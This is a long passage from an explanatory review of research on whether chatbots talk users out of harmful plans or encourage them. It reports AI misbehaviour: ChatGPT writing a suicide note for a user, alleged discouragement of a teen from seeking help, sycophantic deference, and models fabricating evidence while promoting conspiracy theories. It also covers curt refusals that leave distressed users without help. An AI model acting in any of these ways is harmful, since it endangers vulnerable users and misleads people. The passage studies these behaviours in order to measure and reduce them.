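# Measuring when chatbots talk users out of harmful plans and when they encourage them

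## What it means for a chatbot to dissuade or encourage

Chatbots are conversational AI systems built on large language models, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, companion characters and therapy apps. Some users are considering a harmful plan, one that would seriously injure them or someone else, such as suicide, an attack or an act motivated by a delusion. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in 2025 that 0.15% of its users each week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is more than 1.35 million of its 900 million users, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). A chatbot can argue against a harmful plan, ignore it, approve of it or help with it. Researchers have started to measure how often each response occurs and whether it changes what the person does.

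NPR's article is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst who died by suicide in February 2025. Rottenberg had set ChatGPT up to act as a therapist named Harry and told it about her suicidal thoughts. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal, and her parents and closest friend did not know how bad things had become. ChatGPT praised her courage in speaking up, recommended professional help and a safety plan, and gave her the number for the US suicide and crisis line, 988. It refused twice when she asked for a suicide note, but wrote one the third time. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of Rottenberg's distress would have come out in her relationships with real people, and that she might still be alive.

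Stacey Freedenthal, a clinical social worker, recounts a very different case in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). An anonymous software engineer and mother had decided to end her life and showed ChatGPT her suicide note. ChatGPT disputed her reasons for dying one by one, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations. She credits ChatGPT with saving her life.

Both women had told ChatGPT how serious things were and, according to the accounts we have, had told nobody else. Reiley may be wrong that her daughter would otherwise have opened up to someone. The engineer might have survived that day even without ChatGPT's reply. The cases show that a chatbot can produce both kinds of reply, but not what effect either reply had.

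### Kinds of reply

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbour is poisoning his water and that he is going to the neighbour's house tonight to get revenge. The table sorts the replies the chatbot might give.

| Kind of reply | What it does | What he might get |
|---|---|---|
| Dissuasion | Argues or steers against the plan | A plea not to go, and a question about who could sit with him tonight |
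| Silence on the plan | Answers something else | Advice on having tap water tested |
| Refusal | Declines to help | A statement that the chatbot can't assist with this |
| Validation of feelings | Acknowledges the emotion | A remark that he sounds frightened and exhausted |
| Validation of the plan | Treats the plan as reasonable | A remark that anyone in his place would want to confront the man |
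| Assistance | Gives practical help | Help working out when the neighbour will be home |
| Encouragement | Endorses or urges the plan | A remark that he has waited long enough |

The borders between these categories are not sharp. Validating a plan already encourages it mildly, and researchers draw the lines in different places. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses separate codes for acknowledging a user's feelings, discouraging self-harm or violence, and facilitating it. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates emotional validation from agreement with a user's beliefs, but puts boundary-setting, pushback and referral to outside help into a single category. A chatbot that argues with the man above and one that curtly declines to talk would therefore be coded the same way. *A Pragmatic Classification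 Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts conversations in which chatbots "encourage, or fail to discourage" suicidal ideation or self-harm, so if the plan were suicide, the tap-water answer would count the same as outright urging. These choices are defensible for each study's purposes, but rates from different studies can't be compared until someone has checked what each one includes.

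The difference between validating a feeling and validating a plan matters more for chatbots than it might for people, because chatbots lean towards agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts warrant. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests for two forms of it, deference (going along with a user's claims even when they are wrong or questionable) and flattery (praise nobody asked for). Deference is more worrying here because many suicidal people believe that they are worthless or a burden on others, and agreeing with that belief supports the plan even if the reply never mentions the plan. Reiley makes a similar complaint about her daughter's log, that the chatbot responded warmly to her daughter's feelings but never asked why she judged herself so harshly.

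Refusal is easy to score and easy to mistake for dissuasion, but it withholds something from the user without changing the plan. Freedenthal argues at Speaking of Suicide that avoiding the subject doesn't make people stop wanting to kill themselves, and that someone who has worked up the nerve to speak may feel rejected. In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that an abrupt refusal can injure a vulnerable user, much as a therapist does by dropping a patient without warning. Their paper is conceptual and rests on counselling theory and a handful of user reports, so it makes the harm plausible but doesn't show how common it is. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) describes conversations in which refusals repeated word for word led to a dead end, with the user escalating or breaking off.

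Still, refusal may prevent harm even if it doesn't change the user's mind. Reducing a suicidal person's access to lethal means helps prevent suicide, and a chatbot that withholds practical information might prevent an injury in a similar way. That depends on the user not finding the information elsewhere or getting it by asking the chatbot again.

One reply can do several of these things at once. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes training ChatGPT not to comply when someone writes about wanting to hurt themselves, but to acknowledge their feelings and steer them toward help, which combines refusal, validation of feelings and dissuasion. A worse reply gives a helpline number along with the material the user asked for, and a scorer who looks only for the number will pass it. Over months of conversation, almost any combination can occur. The parents' complaint described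 in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* alleges that ChatGPT helped a teenager draft a suicide note, ignored early attempts and encouraged him not to seek help. If the allegations are true, the first is assistance, the second is silence, and the third removes an obstacle to the plan without quite encouraging it.

### From a reply to harm

A chatbot's reply may change what the user believes or intends, which may change what the user does and whether anyone is hurt. Most studies measure only one of these steps. Tests that score replies don't measure their effect on the user, experiments on persuasion mostly ask people what they think afterwards, and few studies track what people do, let alone whether anyone is hurt. "Dissuasion" can therefore mean either a reply that argues against the plan or a measured fall in the user's intent or conduct that the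 conversation caused. These two senses are easy to confuse, but a chatbot can argue well against a plan without changing the user's intent. "Encouragement" can likewise mean either a reply that supports the plan or a measured rise in intent or conduct that the conversation caused.

Each step from what a chatbot says to what a user thinks and then does needs its own evidence, and the existing evidence is discouraging. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, point out that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that many patients discharged from emergency care after a suicidal crisis never attend the follow-up. They add that interventions to promote help-seeking have improved people's attitudes to it but not, on average, their behaviour. So one study could correctly find that a chatbot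 always gives the helpline number, and another that users come away with a better opinion of helplines, even if no users call.

A surrogate outcome is a measure used in place of the harm itself. For example, researchers can measure stated suicidal intent instead of suicide attempts, since they can ask about intent the same afternoon. But stated intent can miss people at risk. In one study cited by Speaking of Suicide, half of the people who died by suicide had denied, within the week before their death, that they were considering it. A chatbot that taught users to stop mentioning suicide would appear successful on this measure.

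Some users will also ignore a reply that urges them to carry out a harmful plan. Such a reply is bad whatever follows, but counting these replies doesn't measure how many injuries they cause.

### What a good response would achieve

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines a responsible AI crisis intervention as one that makes the user more ready to take a positive action supported by evidence, while de-escalating any negative action the user intends. Positive actions include seeing a professional, talking to a friend and using a coping technique. The paper draws on written testimony from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, and on interviews with 16 clinicians and advocates.

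The reason for asking for both comes from one clinician's observation that people are often contemplating suicide and getting help at the same moment. Ajmani and colleagues interpret this using the stages of change model, a theory of how people change their behaviour, in which someone moves from contemplation through preparation to action. A person who opens a chatbot in a crisis has probably reached contemplation, but giving them a phone number assumes they are ready to act. Preparation might mean naming a person who could help, or practising what to say to them.

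A conversation can de-escalate a crisis without leading to a positive action. After the conversation, 16% of respondents went to sleep, which Ajmani and colleagues count as a sign of de-escalation but not as a positive action. One of them went to bed frustrated because the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it, but 60% did take a positive action: 22% used a coping skill the chatbot had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative.

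These percentages don't generalize far, because the respondents volunteered through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, 79% of them were satisfied with the chatbot, and only four described turning to it during active suicidal ideation. The definition doesn't depend on the percentages, though. Readiness and de-escalation are changes in the user, so nobody can establish either by reading the chatbot's reply. The definition also fits some plans better than others. De-escalation makes as much sense for a planned attack as for a planned suicide, but readiness to seek help is harder to apply to a man who is sure that his neighbour is poisoning him and sees nothing wrong with himself.

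### Compared with what

Whether a chatbot caused or prevented harm depends on what the user would have done without it. They might have searched the web, called a crisis line, talked to a friend or told no one. Reiley's charge against ChatGPT rests on her belief that her daughter would otherwise have told a person. Freedenthal instead compares ChatGPT with having no one to talk to. She says she would rather people talked to ChatGPT than to nobody, provided it can learn not to enable or encourage suicide.

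The alternative to using a chatbot varies from user to user. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 32% had no access to a professional or a peer at the time of their crisis, and many of them may have had almost no other help. Others had people within reach but chose the chatbot because they feared judgement (33%) or being a burden (26%). More than half had never tried a helpline. A mediocre reply could therefore leave someone better off if they would otherwise have told no one, but worse off if they would otherwise have talked to their sister.

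Without a comparison to what would have happened anyway, a chatbot can look more helpful or more harmful than it is. Ajmani and colleagues cite figures showing that 12.8 million US adults seriously considered suicide in 2023. Speaking of Suicide puts US deaths by suicide that year at almost 50,000, roughly one for every 250 who considered it. The vast majority of people who consider suicide survive, with or without a chatbot, so a survivor's gratitude is weak evidence that the chatbot saved them. Similarly, a death after a conversation doesn't by itself show that the chatbot caused it. About a tenth of Americans who die by suicide have seen a mental health professional in the week before, and people don't conclude from this that the appointment caused the death.

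The net effect of chatbots is the harm they cause minus the harm they prevent, both measured relative to the comparator. Mengesha and colleagues count only the harm caused, but they write that a full analysis has to consider the net effect.

### How studies make the comparison

Nobody can observe the same person on the same night with and without a chatbot. A randomised trial instead assigns people by chance either to receive the chatbot or to join a control group that doesn't. With enough people, the groups differ on average only in what the researchers gave them, so a later difference between them is probably due to that. The result also depends on what the control group receives. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a chatbot than a control group on a waiting list did. That is evidence that the chatbot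 helped more than waiting, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have helped more than a therapist or a call to 988.

Other studies have no human participants at all. The audit by Nepal and colleagues used a simulated user, which is a tester, a script or a second AI model playing a person at risk. Each of 17 chatbots went through 150 conversations that opened with suicidal ideation, the clinical term for thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan or intent. The openings came in three grades: a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and some intent to act. The script then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and the researchers counted how many rounds the chatbot kept suggesting it. (A replay test is a relative of this method. It gives a model a real past conversation up to a certain message and scores the reply the model would have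 given.)

Chatbots persisted for 1.26 more rounds after a disclosure of intent than after a passive wish to be dead. That number is an effect size, a measure of how large a difference is. When studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.5 standard deviations means that the average person in the treated group does better than about 69% of the control group.

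The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.26 was 1.06 to 1.46. If the researchers repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true difference. An interval this narrow rules out chance fairly well, but it doesn't show whether real people turn down help in the script's words, or whether a consumer app behaves like the bare model that Nepal and colleagues tested.

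The audit produced 41,450 replies, too many for people to read, so Nepal and colleagues used LLM judges, which are language models that score replies against a written rubric. The judge that coded the content agreed with a human rater on 91% of judgements in a sample of 100 replies. Agreement can be much lower on the replies that matter most here. Chu and colleagues' judge found only about a third of the replies that human annotators had labelled as boundary-setting, pushback or referral, though it was usually right about those it did find. They therefore treat their rates for this category as lower bounds. Huang and colleagues checked their judge by swapping in two other models, and the ranking of the chatbots barely changed. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't rule out that all three judges overlook the same gentle pushback.

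## Experiments on talking people out of conspiracy beliefs

Some harmful plans depend on a belief. A man who plans to attack his neighbour because he thinks the neighbour is poisoning his water would probably drop the plan if he stopped thinking so. Experiments on people like him would be hard to run ethically, but researchers have run several on a milder, related kind of belief, the conspiracy theory, which explains an event as the secret work of powerful people. These experiments measure changes in people, though mostly in what they believe rather than in what they intend or do.

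### The 2024 experiments

The best-known work is a pair of experiments that the journal Science published in September 2024. Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, paid American adults to complete an online survey with these steps:

1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence that had convinced them.
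2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condensed the answers into one sentence. The participant rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain.
3. The survey software assigned 60% of participants at random to the treatment and the rest to a control group.
4. Treated participants had a three-round written dialogue with GPT-4 Turbo. The model had their reasons and their rating, along with instructions to persuade them that the theory was wrong. Control participants talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs.
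5. Everyone rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, the researchers asked once more after 10 days and after two months.

The dialogues took 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI. The analysis excluded people who hadn't named a genuine conspiracy theory or had rated theirs below 50.

Treated participants lost 21% of their starting confidence in the first experiment and 19% in the second, which is where the widely quoted figure of 20% comes from. Control participants lost 1% and 3%. Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in the first experiment (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of treated participants ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The other 73% of treated participants still thought their theory was at least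 as likely to be true as false.

The change lasted, as average belief didn't move significantly between the end of the dialogue and either follow-up. The effect was still 12.7 points when Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original belief.

They also give the first experiment's effect as 1.15 standard deviations, which would be enormous for an eight-minute conversation. The figure is this large partly because only people who rated their theory at 50 or more could take part. Their starting scores therefore lay close together, and dividing by a small spread gives a large effect size. The effects in points are easier to interpret.

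The effect was smaller among people whose theory mattered more to their worldview. Among those who called it extremely important, the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from just above zero to 11.4. The effect was larger among people with more trust in AI or public institutions.

The dialogue also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that hadn't been discussed. Average belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories, not counting the one under discussion, fell by 3 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group was still 2.5 points below where it had started. In the second experiment, treated participants were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Few people had planned to join a protest in support of their theory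 before the dialogue. Treated participants' intention to do so fell slightly, but chance could explain the difference.

Costello and colleagues also checked whether the model was persuading people with falsehoods. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme, and the dialogue didn't reduce their belief. This group was very small, so its average change in belief is uncertain, but that change differed significantly from the other participants' average.

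### The correction

In June 2026 Science attached an expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the journal looks into them. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the authors had applied their screening criteria differently in the manuscript and in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code had wrongly added rows to the public dataset. Others had found it hard to reproduce some of the reported values. The authors sent Science a corrected analysis and said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

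On 29 September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand added corrected files to *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the public archive they opened in 2024. After consistent screening, the first experiment has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. Of these 2,094 people, the primary analyses include the 2,044 who gave a rating both before and after the dialogue, down from the 2,190 believers in the original abstract. The reduction in belief is still about 20%, and the summary still reports an effect at two months, spillover and changed intentions. The corrected analysis of protest intentions uses only one of the second experiment's two survey waves. The detailed figures above come from the 2024 text, so some may change slightly.

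Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article gives no effect sizes for them. Still, new experiments are more reassuring than a correction to the original data, because the mistake made in merging that data can't affect them. The original team has also repeated the experiment with new participants and newer models.

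### Facts and rapport

A chatbot presents evidence, but it is also polite, patient and fluent, and it seems neutral because it is a machine. To find out which of these matters, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the experiment at a time in *Just the Facts*. They divided 1,290 believers (1,297 in an earlier version of the paper) among eight versions of the experiment. Average belief at the start was about 82.

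| Version | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Model has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate their belief before giving evidence | 10.3 |
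| Model may not use facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts or arguments differed reliably from the standard dialogue. The comparisons could detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, so some of the other changes may matter a little. For example, warning people in advance might weaken the effect by a few points.

In the version without facts, the model could say that the theory was false but couldn't argue why. It used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The model instructed only to inform did much less to build rapport and was just as effective. Across conversations, belief fell further where the model's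 first message contained more evidence or cited more sources, but rapport made no difference. This comparison is weaker than the randomised ones because the researchers didn't control how much evidence each participant received.

These results don't fully apply to a crisis, because a person who feels alone hasn't made a factual mistake. The kind of reply that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to give suicidal users may contain very few facts. It would probably do little to persuade someone who thinks the moon landing was faked, but its warmth may help with loneliness.

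The second experiment in *Just the Facts* had 903 participants and used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard dialogue and by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about something else. A single written message tailored to the participant's belief reduced it by 11.8 points, so the back-and-forth added little, and perhaps nothing. Belief also fell substantially among people who distrusted AI and among those whose friends and family shared their theory.

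Whether people know they are talking to a machine doesn't seem to matter much. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, ran a preregistered experiment with 955 people, some of whom believed they were talking to a human expert. Belief in conspiracies fell by a similar amount either way. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, writes that the persuasive power seems to come from the quality of the arguments.

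### Fresh events and political beliefs

If chatbots reduce conspiracy beliefs mainly by presenting evidence, they should be less effective when little evidence is available. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the days after two shootings. The first was the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was publicly known about the gunman's motives. The second was the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, when a little more was known. Of the 789 people in the Trump experiment, 472 leaned towards a conspiracy theory about the shooting. The Kirk experiment had 1,042 people who leaned towards a conspiracy theory about that shooting.

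The researchers gave versions of Google's Gemini model a file of confirmed facts, debunked rumours and open questions. Some participants discussed their theory with the model, some discussed cats and dogs with it, and some read a list of 15 facts about the shooting. Discussing the theory reduced belief by 7.0 points more than chatting about pets in the Trump experiment and 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment, roughly half the effect in the 2024 experiments. In both new experiments, it also reduced belief by about 6 points more than reading the list of facts. The shortage of evidence may explain the smaller effect, but the new experiments also used different models and included some people whose views were only possibly conspiratorial.

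Because so little was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown and asked participants what would change their minds. This is encouraging for private beliefs, such as a suspicion about a neighbour, where a chatbot can't look up the answer. But the model still had a file of facts to work with, which it wouldn't have for a suspicion about a neighbour.

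It is unclear whether such a dialogue makes people more sceptical of conspiracy theories about the next event. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police caught a second gunman. Believers who had gone through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of saying that the truth about the second attempt would stay hidden from most people. But in the month after the Kirk experiment, the dialogue made no detectable difference to beliefs about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the debunking group, but that difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for who had come back for the follow-up.

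Other experiments have targeted beliefs closer to people's identities. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed fraud had tainted the 2020 US election. Dialogues that answered each person's specific claim reduced their confidence in it more than an unrelated chat or simply telling them the claim was wrong. Appealing to participants' values worked no better than giving them information, and confidence fell most among the strongest deniers.

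In an experiment with 1,224 US adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced their belief relative to two control conditions. Among participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, it also made that view more favourable. So changing a belief about a group can also change feelings towards the group, which are closer than beliefs to how people treat its members.

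### Models that argue for a conspiracy

The same method can also test whether chatbots talk people into conspiracy beliefs. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans in four experiments to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, one they rated between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. Choosing uncertain people made the comparison fair, since committed believers differ from committed sceptics in many other ways. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

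| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, restricted to accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

On average, most of the models could persuade people of a conspiracy theory about as well as they could talk them out of one. The standard GPT-4o that OpenAI offered at the time tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. The models could invent evidence, and some often did. Fact-checking software rated as false 89% of the relevant claims that Gemini 3 Pro made while promoting a theory, and 41% of those made by Claude Opus 4.6.

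Debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon the theory.

The researchers also found that instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments reduced the rise in belief by about two-thirds, while debunking remained nearly as effective. In 15% of conversations, the model didn't try to promote the theory, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. The safeguard is incomplete because a model can mislead people by selecting true statements and leaving out the context. Even without this instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly disobeyed the request to promote conspiracies, and belief fell by 14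 points among the participants it was supposed to persuade.

In the first two experiments, participants rated the model that promoted their theory as more collaborative than the one that disputed it, and thought its arguments were stronger. This is a reason to worry about training chatbots on users' approval, because people may reward replies that harm them. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, the ratings favoured debunking, so the preference may depend on the model.

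Afterwards, Costello and colleagues told everyone in the promotion group that the model might have misled them, and had them talk to a second model that rebutted the first model's false claims. In the first experiment, this reduced belief by 19 points, to 6 points below where it had started. This shows that people can recover from a few minutes of misleading argument if the correction comes immediately. Someone who has spent months with a chatbot that agrees with them might be much harder to correct.

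### From conspiracy beliefs to harmful plans

The participants in these experiments had signed up for online surveys, typically for pay, and most had to pass attention checks. In several experiments they also had to show they could write coherently. Someone in a panic or a psychotic episode might not pass this screening. Costello, Pennycook and Rand say they don't know whether the dialogues would work on more entrenched believers, such as people active in conspiracy groups. Psychiatrists define a delusion partly by its resistance to contrary evidence, so a method that works by supplying evidence may work worst on the people whose beliefs are most dangerous.

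The researchers also decided what the model would do. An ordinary chatbot has no file of counter-evidence or instructions to change the user's mind when a man tells it about his neighbour. The version that only informed people also worked, which suggests that a chatbot doesn't need instructions to persuade, but it does need to disagree, and a sycophantic model may not. The experiments therefore give some idea of how well a chatbot can change people's minds, but not of how often it does so unprompted. Users can also leave the conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue without finishing the survey, compared with three in the group that discussed pets.

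Suicidal people present a different problem, because their reasons for dying usually concern their own lives, and public records can't show whether someone is a burden on their family. But a chatbot may have evidence from what the person has already told it. ChatGPT used such details in its reply to the engineer's suicide note. That reply resembles the tailored rebuttals in these experiments more than it resembles a referral to a helpline, but none of the experiments tested a reply like it.

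Suicidal people are also often ambivalent, which makes them more like the uncertain participants than the committed believers. Arguments for and against a conspiracy theory both had large effects on the uncertain participants. If the same is true of someone who is undecided about suicide, a chatbot that argues for the plan could do about as much harm as a good reply could prevent. The comparison is loose, because being unsure about a conspiracy theory is very different from being unsure whether to go on living.

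Even where the belief change does carry over, it may be too small to stop someone from acting. Suppose the man starts out 80% sure that his neighbour is poisoning him and ends up 66% sure, about the average change in the dialogues with GPT-5.2. He still thinks it's probably true, and he might wait and have the water tested, or he might go to the house anyway. We can't tell from an average fall of 14 points how many people in his position would drop their plans. But the effect appears within minutes, so if he plans to act tonight, a small doubt that lasts until morning could be enough to stop him.

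Only one of these experiments included direct questions about violence. After the Kirk dialogues, Costello, Rabb and colleagues asked participants how justified it was for members of their own party to use violence for political ends, and whether it was acceptable to threaten or harass opponents. The debunking dialogue reduced belief in the conspiracy theories but had no effect on support for violence. Support averaged about 12 out of 100 in both the debunking group and the group that discussed pets, so there was little room for it to fall. An experiment on ordinary survey-takers also provides little evidence about the rare person who is considering an attack.

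The fourth experiment on promoting conspiracies provides more direct evidence that changes in belief may not predict changes in conduct. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the dialogue, and to say how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After promotion by Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, it rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance, although belief rose by more than 20 points on the 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe. Sharing a post is a small act, and the experiment measured only the intention to do it, so forecasting riskier conduct would require trials that record what people do.

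## Experiments that followed what people did after a chatbot's advice

Few randomised experiments record what people do after a chatbot advises them. Those below concern rude comments, career worries, quarrels, petitions and donations, and none involved a harmful plan. But they do test whether people who change their minds also change their behaviour, which the conspiracy experiments mostly did not.

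### Chatbots for people who post toxic comments

The closest thing to a field test of dissuasion took place on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with the moderators of seven subreddits, the largest of which had 37 million members. When a subreddit removed a comment and a separate program also rated it as probably toxic, the researchers invited its author to talk to a chatbot. Toxic comments are rude enough to drive people out of a discussion, and include insults and threats of violence.

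Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 of the 7,393 people invited (12%) agreed to take part without payment. In the first wave of invitations, the researchers mentioned the removed comment, and 20% of people accepted. In the second wave, they asked more generally about the person's behavior on Reddit, and 9% accepted. They then randomly assigned the volunteers to talk with a chatbot or to join a control group that had no conversation.

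The first wave used three chatbots that all began by asking why the person had written the comment. One had no particular style, one told stories about the damage toxic comments do, and one appealed to the community's norms. Many participants found them condescending. For the second wave, the researchers wrote more casual instructions that put less weight on the removed comment. One of the two new chatbots opened by asking what makes an online conversation productive, and the other by asking whether the person had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of. All five used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are far weaker than current models.

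With the new approach, the share of conversations with some hostility fell from 29% to 11%, and the share in which the participant reflected on their own behaviour rose from 12% to 34%. Some people asked for advice on how to change, and one confided that they were lonely and that they lashed out when strangers rejected them. Someone who read only the transcripts would probably have judged the second wave a success.

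The participants' later comments don't support that. Foote and colleagues compared each person's comments from the four weeks before the removal with those from the four weeks after, and checked for further removals and suspensions. The table shows how the chatbot groups differed from the control group, with 95% confidence intervals. Negative numbers mean the chatbot groups behaved better.

| Outcome | First wave | Second wave |
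|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of comments (standard deviations) | −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | +0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic (standard deviations) | −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | +0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
| Had another comment removed (percentage points) | −2.4 (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Reddit suspended the account (percentage points) | Not measured | −0.8 (−6.3 to 4.6) |

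None of these differences is statistically significant, and neither is the effect of any single chatbot. The storytelling version had the largest estimated reduction in removals, 7 points below the control group, but its interval runs from 20 points below to 6 points above.

The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one. In the second wave, about 60% of the control group had another comment removed within the month, and the chatbots could have lowered that share by 8 percentage points or raised it by about as much. An effect would be harder to detect because the median conversation had only three messages from each side and the chatbot groups include people who never answered the first question.

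Foote and colleagues suggest that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway, so they had little room to improve. People with a more toxic record did tend to be more hostile to the chatbot. Another possibility is that participants wanted to change and couldn't. Many already knew that their comments were wrong, so a chatbot's explanation would have told them nothing new. People who had reflective conversations changed no more than the others did, so a user's good intentions at the end of a chat were a poor proxy for later behavior in this study.

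### Following personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial with more encouraging numbers, though they are harder to interpret. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports on a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship problem with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to the same model about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned to say whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

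Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. The difference is 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

The trial doesn't show that the chatbot changed what three-quarters of people did, or even what 16% of them did. The control group also received advice, about hobbies, so the trial compares how often people follow two kinds of advice. Someone who already meant to see a doctor counts as having followed GPT-4o's advice if it told them to see one. Measuring the effect of the advice would require a group with the same problems who received no advice or different advice. The answers are also self-reported, and some people may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

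LLM judges rated how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each piece of advice was. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and more than 60% of the time even in the highest-stakes categories. They followed advice most often for problems of middling severity and least often for the most severe problems, though still 62% of the time. These are correlations, because participants chose their own problems and steered their own conversations.

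The trial also can't show whether people follow harmful advice, because a program checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Only 0.09% of the model's replies were potentially harmful, and without the check they would have reached 22 participants. There is some evidence that people are selective about the AI advice they follow. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This selectivity protects people less when a chatbot argues fluently for harmful advice.

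The advice did not improve participants' well-being. Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. In every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, roughly 6% to 8% of people had become clearly more depressed or anxious by the follow-up. Without a control group, it would have been easy to blame the advice for those cases.

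People followed GPT-4o's advice slightly more often when it had personal information about them (77.7% against 73.6%). But a single conversation is very different from months of them. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot every day for five days, and found that growing closeness to the chatbot came mainly from repeated use, not personalisation. In an earlier pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to prevent that, but people using an ordinary chatbot at home have no research team to read their transcripts and make such changes.

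### Flattering replies in personal conflicts

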